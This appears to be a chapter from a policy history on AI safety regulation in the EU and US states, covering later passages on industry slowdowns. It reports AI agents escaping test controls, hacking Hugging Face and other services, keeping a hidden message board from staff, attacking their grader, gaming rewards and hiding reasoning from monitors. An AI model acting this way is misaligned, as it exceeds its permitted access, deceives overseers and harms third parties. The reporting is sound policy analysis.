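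Members of the safety movement had more visible influence on the code of practice than on the Act itself. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. Companies' own safety frameworks were the model for the code's safety chapter. A signatory writes a framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and sends the AI Office a report on each new model that poses systemic risk. The chapter also generally calls for outside evaluation. It names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. All but manipulation have been among the movement's main concerns for years. The four differ greatly from the Parliament's 2023 list, which included risks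 to the environment and democracy.

In March 2025, some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act complained that a draft of the Code had made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, which they said they had never intended. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, reported that the lawmakers blamed lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration. That June, Nemitz and Oueslati similarly complained that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access to the drafting. It may have helped the movement that its priorities suited the companies better than wider duties on rights would have. Corporate Europe Observatory had argued in 2023 that talk of existential risk gave big technology companies access to politicians.

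*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey Articles 53 and 55 and find another way to show that it does. This makes the European rules harder to escape than a company's own framework, which the company can rewrite, as Anthropic did.

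### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored them. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

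A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). Talks on the package had broken down in the spring, mainly over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The general-purpose rules kept their date, possibly because they burden a few mostly American developers, while the high-risk rules affect many European manufacturers.

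The AI Office has about 145 staff, of whom 38 work in its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for another 38 people in the 2027 budget. The office has also issued a €9.08 million tender for outside contractors to help assess the risks of models (Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office (The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). Bengio is a member, and the chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the researcher who criticised Anthropic for how it had used its safety commitments.

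The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. A legal analysis on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU and saw the process directly, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the main rules.

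By then the office had more urgent problems, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Claude's attacks on three organisations during tests, which Anthropic had disclosed in July. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, convened the scientific panel to discuss these and other incidents. The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Virkkunen said that warnings of extinction might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

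It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, not to those still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during tests but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). A court may have to decide. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office would have little power over accidents inside the companies, where the most capable models are often in use for months before release.

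In November the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three safety groups urged European leaders to follow the requests with tests of the models and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The groups also wanted the EU to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, since the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

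Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would probably anger President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

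### What companies have changed so far

The most visible change is in what companies tell the authorities. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the July incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A duty to report serious incidents plausibly explains this, since neither company had an obvious commercial motive to brief a regulator that could soon fine it. But both announced the incidents soon afterwards, so the Commission may have learned of them only slightly earlier than it otherwise would have.

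There is much less evidence that the Act has changed how companies build or release models. OpenAI had signed the Code, yet the break-in at Hugging Face still happened. OpenAI paused training in August, the month the Commission gained its powers, but gave other reasons for doing so. The AI Office has not announced any fines or orders to change or withdraw a model. A year after the law began to require summaries of training data, one of its less demanding duties, more than 30 companies still had not published one.

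## State laws in the US: the SB 1047 veto and what followed

Congress has passed nothing like the EU's AI Act, so the American fight over binding rules for frontier models has taken place mostly in the states. It started in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill by Wiener, and New York and Illinois have since copied much of it. President Trump and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from passing such laws.

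### What SB 1047 would have required

Three groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which belongs to the safety movement; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on incomes and corporate power. In California, sponsoring a bill means backing it from the start and campaigning for it.

The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Harm on that scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with little human oversight and its actions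 would be a serious crime if a person committed them.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it from theft, be able to shut down the model and every copy the developer controlled, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

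The bill would have let the attorney general sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation harmed people or property, or put the public in imminent danger, a court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The court could also have awarded damages and ordered the company to change its conduct. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, it could have compared the developer's protocol with those of its competitors. That would have given each company a reason to keep up with the most careful one, although the comparison would have been less useful if they were all careless.

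Legislators amended the bill at least nine times. The California Legislature's April 2024 version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* would have created a Frontier Model Division and required developers to certify compliance every year. By August lawmakers had replaced the division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and the certification with a signed statement. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the last two rounds of amendments to 19 and 22 August, a week before the final votes.

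Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed it, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, said the bill would have stifled innovation. Wiener described it as a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law what the large companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Even if the companies had already made these promises, they had reason to object to making them binding.

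The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The Senate vote was large enough, but the Assembly was six votes short.

### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the argument that a state should leave AI regulation to Washington. He objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled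 sensitive data, so strict standards would apply to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do.

Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53. That bill has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it also leaves out small specialised models. The two bills differ much more in what they require of companies. SB 53 has no compulsory audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing dangerous models, and its fines are far lower. The burden on companies therefore probably mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggests, though the message did note that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But by 2025 he also had the evidence he had asked for, from a group of experts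 he appointed on the day of the veto.

### From the expert report to SB 53

Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group, which published its final report in June 2025. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis of SB 53, quotes the report at length. The group found growing evidence that AI could cause severe harm through hacking, biological attacks or loss of control. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" policy, in which companies would disclose how they managed these risks, report serious incidents and let employees raise concerns safely.

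Wiener built SB 53 on those recommendations. Its sponsors were Encode and Economic Security California Action, both of which had sponsored SB 1047, and a newer safety group, the Secure AI Project. The committee's analysis lists 48 supporters. About a dozen of them, including the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI. The others include the state's union federation, the California Democratic Party, the University of California, and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. All eight listed opponents were business associations.

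In a letter, the sponsors' coalition called the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still objected that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that companies would have to plan for speculative dangers, and that detailed reports could expose business secrets and weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

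Legislators weakened the bill further before they passed it. An earlier version let the attorney general change which developers the law covered as technology advanced. The version Newsom signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only lets a state department recommend that the Legislature make such changes.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. As Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains, Hochul negotiated lower penalties, a new oversight office and the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the final law also adopts much of California's definition of catastrophic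 risk. That definition covers a foreseeable danger that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

The table compares the bill Newsom vetoed with the two laws that followed.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training and published with redactions | Published framework, which the company must follow | Published framework, which the company must follow |
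| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban | No ban |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut down the model | None | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | No annual audit |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and advisers | Protects employees who work on safety risks | Not among the law's main requirements |
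| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Summaries of the New York law differ on whether it requires audits and how often. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists an annual audit in the version signed in December. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) mentions a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a guide to the final text, does not list an audit among the main requirements.

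Both laws kept the disclosure duties and dropped those that could stop a company from releasing a model. Under SB 53, the state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own safety framework. But each company writes its own framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking the law, as long as it published its reasons. SB 1047 would have held a developer to a standard of reasonable care whatever its own policy required. The fines are also small, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties.

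SB 53 improved on SB 1047 in one respect, by requiring large developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It therefore covers models used only inside a company, which the EU's AI Act may not.

### A defeat or a first bid?

The veto can be read as proof that the movement loses when its proposals become expensive for powerful companies. Two of the world's best-known AI scientists supported the bill, and large majorities in both houses passed it. The governor accepted the movement's account of the danger but vetoed the bill anyway. A year later, its sponsors promoted a replacement by arguing that companies already did most of what the new bill required. The replacement left out the duties that would have changed what companies built or released.

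On the day of the veto, three supporters of the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the decision a setback but said they would keep working on legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). The veto led to the expert group, the group's report supplied the main provisions of SB 53, and other states copied SB 53's thresholds and definitions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

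The votes suggest that compromise was needed mainly to win over the governor. The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, almost the same margin as for SB 1047. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* records that votes in favor in the Assembly rose from 48 for SB 1047 to 59 for SB 53. Legislators had already passed the stronger bill, and a different governor might have signed it.

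Even without SB 1047, California would almost certainly have regulated AI in other ways. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. Without the bill, he would have been less likely to set up a group to study frontier models, and a law about biological weapons and loss of control would probably have come later, if at all. The movement can therefore claim much of the credit for the subject of SB 53, but less for any change in how companies behave, because several had published frameworks before the law required them.

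In July 2026 Illinois restored one of the lost duties when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law makes Illinois the first state to require annual outside audits of large developers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. But Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing, WTOP News reported. One of the bill's sponsors had cited Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that the danger was real.

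The Illinois audits are the best evidence for treating SB 1047 as an opening bid, but they start in January 2028, two years after the vetoed bill would have required them. Between those dates, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was not monitoring the model, but the first annual audit under SB 1047 might not have been finished by July 2026.

### Compliance and enforcement so far

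SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but the public knows little about what it has produced. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records law. The office must publish its first anonymised summary of them by January 2027. Before the bill passed, California's justice department estimated that enforcement would require eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it would need extra money.

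The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in the law. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone, and the break-in did neither. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is arguable whether that clause applied. The break-in fits much better under SB 1047, which would have required a report whenever a critical failure of controls, or a model acting without a user's request, demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

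Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. His office called the break-in "entirely foreseeable" in a statement carried by the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that about 700 AI agents allegedly took part over two and a half days. Bonta's complaint also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

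Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, both of which are much older than the AI safety movement. The competition law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still support his case. But SB 53 provides only for fines, and Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 1047 would have let him ask for such an order directly.

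The fines he requests are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The court might count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

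An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI company has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless the company accepts outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware (*California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*).

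Newsom has also returned to an idea he rejected in 2024. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that he ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape human control. SB 1047 would have required developers to have one for their models before training began.

New York is preparing to enforce its law from January. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by then. It also describes a new university centre that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' frameworks. In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws. California's law created no comparable centre, so New York may be better able to tell whether a company's account of its own safety is true.

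### Who stopped Congress from overriding the states

Congress could override all these laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is known as pre-emption. Republicans in Congress tried this twice in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, and an attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill failed later that year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

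Much of the opposition to pre-emption came from outside the safety movement. Bonta was one of 36 attorneys general from both parties who wrote to Congress that November to oppose the defence bill provision. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), they were especially worried about risks to children and wanted to keep the power to use existing laws and write new ones. State officials have their own reasons to resist losing authority to Washington. Safety advocates also opposed pre-emption, but they can't have supplied most of the 99 votes, and the moratorium would very probably have failed without their help. The coalition nonetheless protected the movement's laws along with rules on deepfakes, chatbots and consumer fraud.

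On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states whose rules he considered onerous. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* notes that the order caused legal uncertainty but lacks the force of an act of Congress. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

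Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law the following summer. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state assembly, said in a statement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* that New York had defeated both the industry's last-minute efforts to wipe out the bill and Trump's attempt to stop it. The law survived only after Hochul cut it back to resemble California's.

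### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, but would let them keep regulating how people use it. In return, large developers would face federal rules stricter than California's.

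The draft borrows heavily from SB 53, including its revenue threshold, its term for a company's safety plan and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk. It would add audits every six months by licensed outsiders with full access to a company's records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The US testing institute would enforce the rules with $300 million over three years. The requirements on developers would expire after three years along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them.

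For someone concerned only with catastrophic risk, the federal proposal could be better than the state laws. Its audits would be twice as frequent as those in Illinois and would cover developers nationwide. Its main weakness is enforcement. The White House has already removed one of the institute's directors, whereas a governor or state attorney general doesn't answer to the president. If federal officials enforced the rules weakly, states would have to wait three years before they could step in.

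The division between development and use could also split the coalition that defeated pre-emption in 2025. States would keep many of the powers that child-safety campaigners care about, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all regulate development. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the draft, said it would let states and parents continue to protect children. But Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed any limit on states' power over either development or use, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, called restricting the states a "generational mistake". Another safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption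 of state laws*, 2026).

The draft's sponsors said they would gather comments before introducing a formal bill, but gave no date. The following month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In September, Bonta and other attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress again, this time asking for immediate federal regulation of the largest AI developers, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

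## Calls to slow AI development, from the 2023 pause letter to the end of 2026

Most AI laws passed so far let companies build models as fast as they like, provided they manage the risks and report on them. Since 2023 some people in the AI safety movement have called for development itself to slow down. For three years the leading companies did not act on such calls. In 2026 several of their chief executives made a milder version of the appeal, and OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training for a few weeks.

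### Two appeals in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

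No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a concession to the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and released it in December. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

That May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of the three leading companies, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. None of those three executives had signed the March letter, which called for a six-month pause. The statement did not commit them to any action.

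In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for technical research. But the signatories also wanted companies to spend the six months agreeing on safety rules that outsiders could audit and helping governments set up regulators, neither of which required stronger models.

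### The break-in at Hugging Face

The idea of slowing AI development had returned before the accidents of July 2026. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, and warned that people might lose control of AI able to build its own successors. Anthropic said a pause could give governments and researchers more time, and its co-founder Jack Clark said AI needed a "brake pedal", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm as Claude Team Warns Risks Could Spiral*.

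On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the attack (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

OpenAI later explained in a technical report that it had been running routine tests of the hacking ability of a model that only its staff used. The models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then attacked OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. For months beforehand, the agents had left one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about.

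The damage was small. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents' behaviour was more alarming, because Amodei wrote that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to examine the case, thought the agents were pursuing a high score rather than a longer-term scheme.

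Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computers. A contractor had left a test environment connected to the internet by mistake. Days later the British testing institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

Hugging Face's chief executive thought carelessness about security was at least part of the problem, and told Forlini that checking agents' logs was basic practice. Companies could fix carelessness in weeks and carry on, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports an experiment that suggests a deeper cause. A model trained on 80 sets of tasks that it could win by cheating went on to misbehave more widely, as a model had in the company's 2025 experiment. In simulations, it tried to escape its test environment,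 attack other companies' systems and tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations.

Anthropic also admitted that by the spring it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them for such flaws. That is a concrete reason to go slower, because a company in a hurry will do less checking.

### The employees' letter and Coxon's resignation

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording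 (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

The 2023 signatories had asked companies to stop, whereas the employees wanted the government to help create a way to slow down in case it was needed. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, also signed. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Ball's comment that most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. For example, if AI that does its own research would otherwise make four years of progress in one, limiting it to two years of progress per year would count as a slowdown in Ball's sense, although AI would be advancing twice as fast as it does now.

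In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked for OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 153 million views in 36 hours, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who works on safety there, added that senior employees were generally the most worried.

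Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
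- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting training. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Hassabis said the essay pointed to the right path. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" but doubted that research itself would slow, and suggested that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. If companies did only that, they could still use their strongest models to build stronger ones, which was Amodei's main fear.

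### The November proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead sketched a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept evaluators inside the company. The law would also limit how fast AI could be used to build new AI. Amodei suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, and that the government should be able to block risky training. The wait might set a company back considerably, or very little if it used the time for tests it needed anyway.

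On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that the two men wanted to measure progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

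Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company that had reached the limit could use reinforcement learning to make its model more dangerous without changing the model's perplexity. The two companies now agree that the pace of AI development should be limited, but disagree about how to measure it.

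### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their own work. Both published accounts of this in August, and the table lists what each said it had stopped.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until staff had cleared or changed each one |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release | Two weeks |
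| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no date for restarting |
| OpenAI | Work on its Astra model that fell short of stricter security rules | Until the work moved to more secure systems |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Until new safeguards were ready, before 31 August |

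OpenAI's spokesperson later told the Associated Press that the company had "paused training of its most advanced models", according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI did pause some training, but it continued smaller runs, other research and product work throughout. It paused partly because of the break-in and partly because its safety framework required stronger safeguards for Astra. Anthropic, which in February had dropped its promise to pause, stopped because of its own incidents.

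Both companies soon released new products. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it disclosed its pause (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, 27 days after saying that it would slow the model's development. OpenAI had never announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much the pause delayed Astra. Brockman ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", where AGI means AI as generally capable as a person (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

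There is some evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used the break-in as the basis for a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task would attack something off limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. OpenAI credited the improvement to a long research programme, so the pause may have had little to do with it. Astra was also better than Sol at hiding its reasoning from monitors when told to, which makes its good test result harder to trust.

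Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry credited the employees' letter with the pauses. The dates only partly support this. OpenAI stopped its riskiest research runs immediately after the break-in, apparently before the letter appeared. Anthropic had slowed down even earlier. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and moved some 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The letter may have encouraged both companies to stop for longer, or at least to talk about it.

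Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the world needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Each company had decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and outsiders knew only what the companies chose to tell them.

### Rivals, courts and presidents

The employees wrote that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Amodei's plan therefore depends on agreements, but American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement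 on AI slowdown* (2026).

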